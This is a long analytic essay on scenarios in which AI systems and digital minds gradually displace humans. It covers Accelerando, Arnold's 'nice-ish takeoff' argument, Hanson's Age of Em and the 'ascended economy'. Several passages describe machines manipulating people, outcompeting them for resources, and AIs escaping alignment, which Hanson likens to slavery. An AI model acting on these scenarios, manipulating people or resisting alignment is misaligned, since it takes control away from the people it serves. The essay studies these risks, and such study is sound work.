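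The texts support the critics on the politics. Banks told Roberts he despised American libertarianism, and described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". More importantly, the Culture's founders broke away from companies, and nobody in it owns the factories, whereas a universal income paid by the owners of the robots would leave those owners in charge. It is harder to show that the novels have changed what any company does. Carroll notes that Musk has named several SpaceX craft after ships in the series, but that is weak evidence. Boucher and McAvan themselves say that science fiction has influenced the industry without determining its course.

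## Accelerando: companies become minds and outcompete people

In *Accelerando*, the British novelist Charles Stross (2005) imagines companies that turn into minds themselves, and people who try to get away from them too late, unlike the founders of Banks's Culture. The book follows three generations of one family through nine linked stories, most of them about a decade apart, while machines take apart much of the solar system. News bulletins between the scenes report on population, computing power and the economy. Together they form a causal model of displacement whose early steps need little more than clever lawyers and fast software.

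### From shell companies to self-aware corporations

In the first story, set around the 2010s, the firms left over from a break-up of Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so quickly that a company has ceased to exist by the time a tax demand reaches it. So far the staff have kept their jobs, writing the same software in the same Mumbai offices.

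Three years later the hero, Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, has more than sixteen thousand companies. Each has three directors and is itself a director of three others. Each runs a program that includes orders to pass further instructions down the line. When his wife's divorce lawyer calls to ask about one of the companies, Macx names its president, secretary and chair, which are all other companies. Those companies also own all its shares. The network works out how to allocate resources, as a state planning office would. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, notes that a government using such a planner could outperform any free market.

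Somebody then attacks the network with automated lawsuits. Half the companies receive one within a day, including claims of wrongful dismissal against firms with no employees. A new suit arrives every sixteen seconds. A week of this would swamp every court in the United States, because the courts work at human speed while both the plaintiffs and the defendants are programs.

For the next few decades most people gain. Marszalski cites Bangladesh, where former rice farmers harvest plastics and the country is on course to become richer than Japan within a generation. By the 2040s, people in rich countries regard genius and long life as basic rights. Four in five people have extended their minds with software or moved them into computers as uploads, which are software copies of human brains.

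In the 2050s, international business law and brain-like computing combine to produce self-aware corporations, which hunt and compete like a new family of species. Stross calls this the immediate cause of humanity's loss of dominance. A consortium of energy brokers has already broken up Mercury to build computers that orbit the sun. The new minds need matter and sunlight to think, and they see unmodified people as a waste of both.

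By the 2070s, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism obsolete, along with the last great human trading empire, run from Hong Kong. Machines are also dismantling Venus, Mars and the Moon. A decade later the swarm of computers darkens Earth's sky, and plants no longer get enough light. People hurry to leave before the machines recycle the planet, and they call the dominant minds the Vile Offspring. Macx's former wife Pamela prefers that name to "mind children", the term hopeful people once used, and compares what happened in those years to ethnic cleansing.

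This sequence can happen without anyone deciding that machines should rule, but it requires governments to let companies own and direct one another with no person ultimately responsible. Nobody in the novel manages to close that loophole. Stross explains the later steps less fully. A network of scripts that files accounts is very different from a mind with its own ambitions, and the novel covers the change from one to the other in a single sentence of a bulletin.

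### Why people cannot join Economics 2.0

Macx's grandson Sirhan explains why people didn't adapt. The first uploads expected a boom and copied themselves to fill whatever computers were available. The copies competed for work, so the price of their labour kept falling. Workers with obsolete skills can normally retrain or live on their investments. Sirhan compares retraining for Economics 2.0 to retraining as a seagull, and even choosing an investment there is beyond an unmodified human.

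Anyone can join the machine economy by modifying themselves, but the necessary extensions replace a person's continuous stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. The result trades superbly but is no longer a person in any sense Sirhan recognises. A guide for newcomers on Saturn calls this "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

Sirhan claims that the best possible trader must lack a continuous self, but Stross doesn't show why. Marszalski connects the novel to an essay in which Bostrom lists things that make human life worth living, such as humour, love, art, games and parenthood. These all take time and resources, so it is easier to believe the weaker claim that competition could squeeze them out, whether or not the winners are conscious.

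### Rich, but much poorer than the neighbours

The last human settlements in the solar system float beneath balloons in Saturn's atmosphere. Food, housing, power and monster trucks are free there. The guide for newcomers describes the society as richer than any they will have heard of, but a "poverty-stricken backwater" by its neighbours' standards.

The settlers' richer neighbours would harm them mainly by competing for the same matter and energy. Suppose settlers would pay 100 for a tonne of silicon to build homes, while a machine can earn 100,000 with it. In an open market, the machine would outbid them for every tonne. Settlers who already own silicon could sell it for a fortune, but would then depend on whatever they received in exchange. Kulveit and colleagues would call this a slide from relative to absolute disempowerment, which ends when the settlers can't afford the materials they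 need to live.

Trading with the neighbours is also dangerous. The guide lists contracts with anyone running Economics 2.0 among things that are legal but stupid, alongside giving bank details to the author of a Nigerian fraud email. The settlers can't foresee what a clause will mean once the other party has redesigned itself several times, and no court they trust can make it pay if it cheats. Economists generally expect voluntary trade to benefit both sides, even when one side is better at everything, but they assume that each side understands the deal and has some remedy if the other cheats.

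An uploaded copy of Macx's daughter Amber returns from a long voyage to discover that the Amber who stayed at home went bankrupt. Self-directing corporations have bought the debts, and their bailiffs give the family less than an hour and a half to surrender its memories. During the voyage, an alien network had stored her as a kind of currency to back trades in the future of the human species. Marszalski remarks that few people today understand their own economy. They get by partly because the people on the other side of most bargains don't understand it much better.

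### What survives

Much of human life continues on Saturn. People shop for clothes, worship, argue with their parents and stand for election. Their numbers grow because the Vile Offspring keep sending them "resimulated" people, reconstructed from the writings of the dead and the genes of living relatives. Nobody on Saturn knows why the Vile Offspring do this. The newcomers may take the name of the person they resemble, but they have no right to that person's property, and almost none of their skills are worth anything.

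The settlement forbids limited liability companies, and the guide gives the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, as the reason. Owners of such a company can lose only what they put in, so it can take risks for which no one is fully liable. The ban removes the legal form from which the self-aware corporations grew, but it comes decades too late and binds only people who were already behaving well. *How to Count AIs* recommends roughly the opposite, a corporate form designed for AI, partly so that courts have someone to hold responsible.

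Saturn's citizens serve on juries and take part in government, but the city's executive is a superhuman intelligence that happens to like the company of people. They depend on its goodwill, much as the Culture's citizens depend on the Minds, but their protector has far stronger enemies. Marszalski likens the settlement to Bostrom's singleton, though a singleton can prevent any threat to its rule and these people are looking for somewhere to hide. Amber campaigns to build a starship, arguing that they have at most a billion seconds (about 32 years) left. She loses the election, but some people leave anyway.

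The last story takes place around a dim star several light years away, among people whose grandparents would mostly recognise them. Stross says the ending is not happy, although it reads that way. In a reply under an essay about the novel, he explained that the narrator is Aineko, the family's robot cat. Aineko is a superintelligence that has learned people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. The survivors in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own purposes, and most of humanity is dead by the previous chapter. Posting on Hacker News as cstross in May 2026, he denied that the book is optimistic about technology and said the whole human species is extinct by the end.

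Readers can easily miss the catastrophe because it happens mostly in the background while the family bickers, and the human population in the bulletin for the 2080s is still six billion, excluding copies and simulations. Some readers even thought Stross believed a singularity was imminent, which he corrects in a passage Hanson quotes in *Stross on Singularity*. If Aineko, the cat, controls events in the last chapter, human love and family feeling survive, but only as long as the cat finds them useful.

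### Arnold's argument that a gentle takeoff still ends badly

Stross was answering Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon. In October 2025, Arnold collected the novel's bulletins in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*. The essay addresses people who expect AI to advance gradually among many competing powers, with good defences and something like a normal economy. Arnold thinks they picture only the early years of such a world, and he offers the novel to illustrate the later ones. He considers the novel about as hopeful as a coherent story can be if nobody ever builds strong, permanent safeguards. He also values that Stross was not campaigning for anything, although a novelist is biased by the need for a plot that people can follow.

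Arnold made the argument explicit in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. He grants his opponents that superintelligent machines turn out fairly nice, experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings, defences catch most runaway AIs, and the machines agree to leave Earth alone. But he assumes people never solve alignment fully enough to trust machines far cleverer than themselves. Even with those concessions, he expects most biological humans to die, die out or give up their humanity within 10 to 80 years. He doesn't calculate this range, and he thinks both 80 years and the hopeful starting assumptions are very unrealistic.

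The argument assumes that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that at least some lineages of them will want to spread as widely as possible. It also assumes that the solar system's unclaimed resources will run out, that rivals will take or contest those beyond it, and that power is divided, so no authority can overrule everyone else. Natural selection then acts on the machines, because lineages that seize more resources leave more descendants, and the descendants inherit the drive to seize them. Arnold adds that this would happen hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, so a few decades could bring thousands of years' worth of change.

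A made-up example shows how even a tiny expansionist lineage can come to hold most resources. Suppose it starts with a millionth of the total and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else's grow by 5% a year. After ten years it still has less than a thousandth of all resources, but after twenty-two years it has more than half. This happens however kind the other agents are, unless they stop the lineage or start to copy it.

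Kindness may not last even without such a lineage. Arnold illustrates this with Factorio, a computer game in which a stranded traveller has to industrialise a planet to build a rocket home, and pollution provokes the native creatures. He tried to play considerately, switching to solar power early and spending a long time looking for an oil field that did not lie under a colony. When creatures near one of his iron mines began attacking, he noticed how easily he could wipe out their camp, and how readily he could call it merciful, since so many died attacking him. He held back, but he understood better how empires behave. He also gives real examples, such as the United States taking land from Native Americans and returning a little poor-quality land once its control was secure.

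The analogy suggests that restraint gets harder as the stronger side's needs grow and the weaker side's resistance becomes a nuisance. It doesn't show that restraint fails, since Arnold did restrain himself. Arnold also accepts that a machine, unlike a player, might be able to rewrite itself so that it no longer felt the temptation. A commenter doubted that many would, because billionaires could bind themselves in a similar way by giving away most of their money, and few do. Arnold expects AIs to be much better than billionaires at changing themselves, but he worries more that their successors would have to stay nice as well.

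Another commenter thought that Arnold's conclusion doesn't depend on selection or alien motives. Humans ran the colonial empires, so if a few people commanded all the machines, everyone else might fare as badly as the colonized did. This reply makes the conclusion more robust, but the cause becomes the gap in power rather than evolution.

### Could the machines agree to stop competing?

Superintelligent agents should be able to see where the competition leads and that most of them would lose. Arnold agrees that they could probably arrange to stop it, and says this would count as a solution. But he objects that the agents that care about anything beyond growth must act while they are still dominant. If they wait a year, generations of faster minds may already have stopped caring. Some may still care a little but see no reason to spend resources on making sure their descendants do.

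In the calculation above, the other agents have ten years to stop the expansionist lineage while it is too small to resist them, but they have to recognise it first. Arnold's hopeful assumptions already include defences that catch runaway replicators, and in the novel a descendant of the World Health Organization contains a million outbreaks of them. A civilisation that can do this has some of the central authority that his fourth premise denies. He could answer that such defences catch crude outbreaks but would miss a lineage that grows by legal trade, because it looks like a successful company. That answer is reasonable, and it makes the dispute partly about what the law allows companies to do.

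An agreement among machines would also serve the machines that made it. As with the cooperation Beren describes, people would benefit only if some of those machines already cared about them.

### How cheap is it to keep people alive?

One commenter argued that whoever holds power after such a takeoff will be so rich that preserving powerless people is "trivially easy". The comment concerns a world in which some humans still command the machines, but the point about resources applies more widely. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share.

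Matter is different, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and in the novel the gas giants take centuries or longer to dismantle. Once Mercury, Venus and Mars are gone, Earth is the largest convenient source of matter left. Keeping several billion people alive somewhere would therefore take far less matter than preserving their planet, and machines that cared a little about people might well move them to habitats.

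Even if humans need few resources, somebody must be willing to provide them. In *Accelerando* the machines leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth. Later generations let the sky darken because different minds are in charge, even though leaving the gap would take no more resources than before. A mild concern for humans is the sort of trait that selection would remove, because it uses resources and brings no return. One commenter compared the likely position of humans to that of chimpanzees and gorillas, which survive in small numbers because they don't compete too directly with humans, and because humans would be sad to lose the last of them.

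If the weaker side can defend a territory, as another reply pointed out, people who fall behind would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Stross gives his refugees some safety of this kind, because his machine civilisations stay near their stars, and a mind that leaves the fast networks at the centre falls hopelessly behind. Arnold doesn't believe that every machine would stay, and a single exception would be enough to threaten the refugees. One of his readers explained how even very short-sighted traders could finance an expedition. Each would buy a claim on a distant star system and sell it a moment later to the next trader, so the claim's price today would reflect the system's eventual value.

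### Muddling through, or a power that never lapses

Some critics accept most of Arnold's forecast but reject the idea of planning against it. One imagines someone in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and wants the whole future of the technology to go well. That person couldn't foresee electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet, and a detailed plan would have failed or done harm. This critic thinks handing control of the future to a central power today would be even worse, because people might never escape it.

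Arnold concedes that he has no plan that avoids muddling altogether, but replies that a little foresight is still possible, since anyone who saw the first steam train and did not expect enormous change was badly mistaken. The comparison with steam also favours him because societies had generations to correct the mistakes of industrialisation, while on his premises the machines would leave people very little time. The critic claims only that grand plans make things worse, and hesitates to say that muddling through will probably work.

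Some optimists question the starting point, expecting AIs to turn out aligned even though nobody will ever prove it. Arnold says his essay doesn't argue against this view. If the optimists are right, the first generations of powerful machines would want to build the safeguards he asks for, and might do so in time. His argument therefore applies to machines that are somewhat nice, and discussing evolution can't settle how nice they will be.

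Arnold recalls that when people call a future of unconscious machines horrifying, Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing. Preventing that future would require a power that could stop every dangerous replicator everywhere and stay stronger than all of them for good. Such a safeguard is itself alarming, because it could easily freeze civilisation. Arnold accepts this, and says the safeguard would also need the judgement to permit strange and valuable things that nobody has yet thought of. He has considered one alternative, sending uploaded people to every star before the expansionists set out, but dislikes it because it risks war between the colonists and their pursuers, and because some colonists would probably abuse the minds in their care.

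A power with a narrower task might be less frightening. One commenter suggested that it would only need to slow change down, for instance by requiring long trials in a simulated world before any change. A rule that limited copying and forbade theft would not affect art, religion or most of politics. But anyone enforcing even this rule would have to inspect every computer large enough to hold a mind, which would require more surveillance than any government has ever had.

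## The Age of Em: copied human minds do all the work

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy human brains into computers before they learned to write intelligent software. He explained why the uploads' pay would keep falling, eleven years before *Accelerando* described it. He expanded his answer into a nonfiction book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which calls the copies "ems", short for emulations. Hanson takes this one new technology, assumes that ems respond to prices much as people do, and applies ordinary economics to everything from wages to the pipes that cool the buildings.

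Hanson is fairly modest about his analysis. *Book Review: Age of Em* (Scott Alexander, 2016) quotes his estimate that it will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.

The main assumption is that copying a brain is easier than understanding one. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers could copy a person's brain if they knew how each type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs and how that person's cells connect. Hanson thought this might take about a century, and that AI would take longer.

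### Why wages fall to the cost of running a copy

High pay normally attracts new workers slowly because someone has to raise and train them, but a copied em is already trained. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered financing for a copy of herself. She keeps her job and her spouse, while the copy starts from scratch with a loan to pay for its computer. She may well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living even with the loan repayments.

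Suppose a copy of a lawyer costs $1 an hour to run, including loan payments, and its work sells for $50 an hour. Each copy earns a profit of $49 an hour, so lenders will finance more. As copies multiply, the price of legal work falls, and copying stops only when the price gets close to $1. If clients still spend the same total on contracts, they will employ fifty times as many lawyers, and a large share of those may be copies of one woman. A biological lawyer who works eight hours a day at $1 an hour earns $8, which is not enough for food and rent.

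Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing uploads in each trade, enough that they can't all agree to keep their pay high. If no upload knows a trade, a lender can finance a copy to learn it.

Human pay could rise before it falls. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Workers whose jobs are taken by machines lose out, but the rest often earn more, because cheap machine work makes their own work more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of machinists and designers. Ems would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so they would take over most jobs almost at once. A few jobs might remain for humans, such as serving rich people who insist on a human waiter.

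People who own assets would do far better. Hanson expects land, and businesses that build or supply the machines, to gain value about as fast as the economy grows. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 invested in it would become about $10 million in ten months. Someone with no savings would have nothing to invest, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that most wealth consists of people's ability to work. He advised readers to buy shares and property and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages, though a market for future wages barely exists.

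Hanson's claim that uploads could make almost everyone better off is correct in that total wealth rises, but many people would gain only if somebody gave them a share. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

### How fast the economy grows and what ems live on

Hanson bases his growth figures on two earlier jumps in the growth rate. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. Hanson wrote that another such jump would make the economy double every week to every month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

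Two jumps are weak evidence, and Hanson calls it foolish to be confident that the pattern will continue. A separate estimate in the book, which Alexander quotes, gives the forecast some support. Today's factories and machine shops take about one to three months to produce a set of machines equal to their own. Growth at that pace would be conceivable if skilled labour were unlimited and mines and power stations could keep up.

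The number of ems would grow even faster than the economy, so each em would get poorer. An em's pay would cover the rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, plus spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection. This poverty would not involve hunger or dirt since, as Alexander explains, a virtual mansion costs almost nothing to provide.

Ems would mainly lack free time. Alexander describes an em who goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of the em, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of holidays and starts work in a good mood. Yet these minds spend about 99.9% of the hours they live through working.

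The era might last only one or two calendar years before something stranger replaces it. An em running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience that time as one or two thousand years.

Biological humans would have to keep their investments safe throughout that time. Hanson expects rich ems to protect human property because seizing it would set a precedent that threatened their own. Retired ems, who run slowly to make their savings last, would have the same interest. He also compares ems and humans to short and tall people, who don't massacre each other because they live, trade and marry together.

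But in the same essays, Hanson says that violence is more common between separated groups and that rents would keep most humans out of the em cities. A fast em would also have to wait hours of its own time for a human to finish a sentence. His comparison with short and tall people therefore fits the first months of the em era better than the rest of it. Very few families have kept property for two thousand years.

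### Which minds get copied

Em values change in this scenario even if nobody intends it. Lenders finance copies of the people most likely to repay, and copies of a few such people soon fill most jobs. Hanson expects them to be capable, cooperative and flexible, and to value being alive even when life is short and hard. They would have to do without children, who cost a lot and take years to become useful. They would also see the deletion of a recent copy as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

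An em who loved having copies around would multiply quickly at first but lose out later, because many of those copies would be poor investments. Selection favours ems whose choices bring their whole line of copies the greatest long-term return. Such ems would keep the leisure that makes them work better and give up other luxuries. Hanson suggests that if docile minds were the most productive, the population might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile people.

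Hanson still expects ems to fall in love, gossip, argue, make art and commit crimes. Engineers who copy a brain without understanding it can't easily remove the parts that don't earn money. Hanson also says that people have already adapted to farming and then to industry, each of which took them further from hunter-gatherer life. Ems are therefore much easier to recognise as human than Stross's Vile Offspring. But this protection lasts only while engineers don't understand the brains they copy, and Hanson says the era would end once they could substantially redesign minds.

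### The dream time

Near-subsistence life was normal for most of history, and Hanson thinks it will be normal again for our distant descendants. In a 2009 essay, "This is the Dream Time", the core of which he quotes in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he argues that people living so close to subsistence can't keep habits that fail to help them survive and reproduce. People in rich countries today can, because their wealth protects them from their mistakes, and they can live long and happy lives "even while acting on crazy beliefs". Hanson includes values among these delusions if they don't help a group to last, so a taste for small families and long holidays would count.

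His evidence that this is temporary comes from groups such as the Hutterites, a North American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. Like the expansionist lineage in Arnold's argument, such a group could grow from a millionth of the population to half of it. This would take a little over nine generations if it kept all its children and everyone else only replaced themselves. In practice children leave and birth rates fall, so the calculation illustrates the strength of the pressure and is not a forecast.

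Nine generations is over two centuries, and in 1994 Hanson thought economic growth could stay ahead of human births for some time. Copying would remove that delay, because factories can make new ems as fast as somebody will pay for them. The argument that the dream time has to end holds only if nobody can enforce a limit on copying.

### Hanson's defence of changed values, and the replies

Hanson admits that many readers will dislike the em world, and that people who fight it may be true to their deepest values. He asks them first to see it as a typical em would, including what ems would criticise about us. Foragers would have rejected the way farmers lived, and many farmers would have found the way we live shocking. In the 2008 article he argues that cheap robots could create so much wealth that only "global and draconian enforcement" could keep them out. Modest laws would create a black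 market. Arnold's proposed safeguard against dangerous replicators has the same drawback.

Alexander agrees that our ancestors would be horrified by us, and that a utilitarian would struggle to object to ems who are happy working eighteen hours a day. But he points out that the contented and deeply unattractive society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, low crime and full employment. He suspects that people who approve of all future values in advance are only imagining slightly more progressive versions of their own. He would defend his values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

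Alexander's larger worry is that the ems won't stay human. Hanson expects crude adjustments to em minds, such as switching off sexual desire. Alexander thinks employers would go much further, using a precise equivalent of stimulant drugs to stop workers' minds from wandering, and might also control the part of the brain that produces pleasure. He sees almost no difference between a world of such workers and an economy with no people in it.

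In 1994 Hanson doubted that investors would need such methods, because people already vary enough to fill the jobs. But at the $1 wage, investors probably would need them. If an adjustment lets ems do 1% more work at no extra cost, competition lowers the pay for what an unmodified em does in an hour to about 99 cents, and that em can no longer pay its rent. Human variety might delay the adjustments but wouldn't prevent them. Feelings that help people work, as curiosity and friendship often do, would still survive selection. Alexander is right that competition could remove most of what we value, but he doesn't show that it would remove everything.

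Some people respond that values will change a great deal anyway. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that strange values are therefore not a drawback specific to handing the future to AI. It suggests a deal in which present values govern our region of space and other minds use the distant parts to create as much value as possible.

A reader who replied to Hanson's post *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* (2024) thought the kind of change matters more than the amount. A Stone Age hunter would find our world mostly incomprehensible, but would recognise families, love and beauty in it. He would see nothing to care about in a future full of empty, spotless houses. He would find things to care about in the em world as Hanson describes it, but probably not in Alexander's version.

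### Competition as a cure for cultural drift

Since about 2023 Hanson has worried more about the values of today's humans. By "drift" he means cultural change that no competition corrects, which is narrower than value drift in general. If a thousand separate cultures change at random, some become worse at surviving, and others replace them. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, explains that the world now has far fewer cultures, and less war and famine to weed out the failures, so bad changes can pile up.

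Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. He expects world population to start shrinking within decades and innovation to stall after about seventy more years of progress. In a few centuries, communities such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose populations double about every twenty years, would replace today's dominant culture. In October 2026, Hanson was still warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt without mass death.

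Hanson thinks digital minds could offer a way out of cultural drift. They would multiply until their wages fell to subsistence, and cultures that worked badly would fail. In 1994 he treated this poverty as something ems would accept, but he now sees it as part of the solution. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes people will neither love AIs so much that they shield them from capitalism nor fear them so much that they tie them to human culture.

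Hanson is consistent in accepting enormous changes in digital minds while deploring much smaller ones in people, because he judges a change by whether it helps a culture last, not by whether he likes it. But that standard is the weak point of his argument. A reader objected that he mixes up several kinds of success, since an AI can succeed by earning money for its owner, which is different from helping a human culture spread or people have children. The reader added that the obvious way for AI cultures to adapt is to cut humans out. Competition among AIs would not raise human birth rates, so it solves Hanson's problem only if AIs count as our descendants.

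### If the first digital workers are trained AIs

Events have not followed the order Hanson expected. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, observes that digital intelligence has come from machine learning and not from brain measurement. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the main obstacle to better brain models is a shortage of experimental data, and uses $100 billion as the budget threshold for mapping all the connections in one human brain. The Allen Institute, which studies the brain, still puts a working emulation a few decades away.

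In 2016, Alexander doubted that ems would arrive before human-level AI. He reports that Hanson informally asked experts how much progress they had seen in their own fields, then put human-level AI at least 400 years away. Alexander replied that engineers rarely copy biology, citing the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

The argument about wages is even stronger for trained AIs than for ems. Copying an em stops when the next copy would no longer find its life worth living, but trained AIs have no such limit unless somebody builds one in. The wage can fall to the cost of the computing, and better software can keep cutting that cost. However, trained AIs don't have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so they would take over some kinds of work before others, and people doing the work that remained might earn more for a while. Arnold's argument about expansionist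 lineages also applies to trained AIs, because it requires only minds that are easy to copy.

The prospects for human property are worse with trained AIs than with ems. Retired ems would share the human interest in safe savings, and ems would have living relatives to speak up for them and for biological people, whereas trained AIs have no retirees or relatives.

The largest difference concerns values. An em loves its children because the person it copies did. Hanson tries to extend this inheritance to AI in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He defines genes as whatever shapes the behaviour of descendants, and says that most of ours have been cultural for ten thousand years. People are training AIs to express and value love, laughter, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass these traits on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and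 that keeping them "aligned" for ever would amount to slavery or mind control.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), on a blog about the evolution of ideas, argues that Hanson misses a basic distinction. Even if we accept his definition, the post argues, natural selection can't tell anyone what to want, and an AI that writes movingly about love may not value it. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, says Hanson's case requires AIs to be no more likely than future humans to kill everyone, seize power, or have values that would make the future nearly worthless. If that were true, a special fear of AI would be mere prejudice.

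Ems start out similar to people because their minds are copied from human brains, while a trained AI's similarity to people depends on how well its training worked. Hanson therefore assumes much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve when he appeals to inheritance. Trained AIs are also easier to alter than copied brains, so a company that would earn more from less human workers could retrain its AIs that way without waiting for selection.

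## The ascended economy and the production web: companies without people

Hanson's ems do nearly all the work, but they are copies of people, so somebody still enjoys the virtual mansions. Other writers have described an economy that leaves nobody to enjoy its wealth. Machines fill every role in a company, including owner and customer, and the companies mine, build and trade among themselves while people receive less and less of what the companies produce. Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed *The Age of Em*, calls this an ascended economy. Versions of the idea from the 1990s included a pension for everyone, but later ones are much more pessimistic.

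### Companies that pay everyone a pension

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to match human abilities by about 2040 and to replace workers, managers and researchers. He later developed the idea in his book *Robot*. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarises the future described in the book, in which fully automated corporations, "owned only nominally by people", compete for market share, mine asteroids and redesign themselves.

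In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) points out that such companies could run out of customers. Hairdressers and musicians earn part of their money from people who work in farming and manufacturing. If robots replace those people, money flows into the automated industries and never returns, because robots don't pay for haircuts. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford. Shareholders could still spend their dividends, but Moravec thought the majority would not tolerate a class of idle hereditary capitalists and would vote to change the system.

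He proposed taxing the companies and paying the money out as pensions, with a retirement age that falls gradually to birth. The tax would also give companies a reason to serve people, because companies as a group could get the money back only by selling people something they want. Basic goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so the companies would have to keep inventing new things to sell, such as robotic playmates, personalised art and holidays around the solar system.

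The arrangement depends on people keeping the vote, robots never getting it, and laws built into the companies' software. These laws would be an elaborate version of Asimov's laws of robotics, perhaps including all of corporate law, with clauses that make companies jointly suppress any rogue and split up when they grow too large.

Moravec noticed some of the difficulties himself. A community that taxes companies too heavily will drive them away. Companies competing for customers will also build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", so people could keep their votes and pensions and still lose control over what they want. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Charles Platt remarked that the system seemed unstable because it needed extra rules for robots that broke the original ones. Moravec agreed and said that writing these laws would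 be the most important thing humanity ever did. Later versions of the idea mostly describe what happens if the tax, the vote or the built-in laws fail.

### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes an economy that may end up with no one to benefit from it. He imagines uploads that can hire specialised software for particular mental tasks. An upload that hires the best module for each task earns more than one that relies on its own abilities, so uploads outsource more and more of their thinking. Eventually only the trading modules may be left, none of them conscious. In a milder outcome, minds remain conscious but give up everything that doesn't pay. He argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent such results.

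Bostrom returned to the idea ten years later in *Superintelligence*, where he described a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit as a "Disneyland with no children". Alexander's post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes the passage. L Rudolf L borrowed the image for the title of a 2023 short story, "A Disneyland Without Children", in which space travellers find a planet whose automated economy is still running although nobody is left to enjoy it.

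This is worse than most forms of replacement because no other being gains what people lose. If happy aliens replaced people, the universe would still contain happiness. But nobody knows whether machines could do all the work of an advanced economy without being conscious. If experience comes with the kind of thinking that skilled work requires, such an economy would have conscious inhabitants, though they might be miserable. Bostrom offers the empty society as an extreme case, not as a forecast.

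Alexander's one faint hope was that trade among vast numbers of tiny machines might form patterns that copy themselves, and that these might evolve into new conscious creatures that take the economy for the laws of physics. He called this part of his post "total crackpottery". Even if it happened, the creatures would inherit nothing people care about, except by coincidence.

### How a battery company loses its people

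In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) explains how ordinary business decisions could lead towards such a world. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually somebody buys a car and drives a child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved with it has some other purpose.

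Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company switches to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. Each step takes away a human purpose that the company used to serve, though nobody decides to remove people from the economy. If this happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies. Alexander compares the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

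Alexander also worried that such companies would be hard to regulate. Programmers had recently begun to build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on shared software without a head office. He imagined an automated ride-sharing service that takes digital currency and pays strangers for computing power. He thought a government could arrest the programmer but would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the service. He overstates the difficulty, since a ban that frightened off most drivers would leave the service with few rides to sell. A company with its own cars, mines and power stations would not need willing drivers, but the police could find and seize its property.

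### Who are the customers?

Companies normally produce things because somebody will buy them, so a company without human customers should go bankrupt. An early commenter on Alexander's essay said that machines could replace managers and investors but not seven billion consumers.

Alexander had already suggested how companies might do without people. In his example, one company uses steel to make mining robots, another uses mining robots to make steel, and each is the other's customer. He thought the pair could in principle go on until they had filled the universe with steel and robots.

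As a simple model of such a loop, suppose a robot digs 5 tonnes of ore before it wears out, and a new robot takes 3 tonnes to build. A firm with 100 robots digs 500 tonnes in a round and builds about 167 new robots. Its stock of robots grows by 67% a round, although no person has bought anything, because each robot digs more ore than its replacement requires. If each robot dug only 2.5 tonnes, the stock would shrink by a sixth every round, and the firm would need money from outside.

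Three hypothetical firms each start with 100 robots. The first keeps every robot it builds. The second gives people 10% of the robots it builds each round. The third gives people 10 robots each round, however large it grows.

| Rounds | Gives nothing | Gives 10% of new robots | Gives 10 robots a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,286 | 759 | 1,108 |
| 10 | 16,538 | 5,767 | 14,072 |
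| 20 | 2.7 million | 333,000 | 2.3 million |

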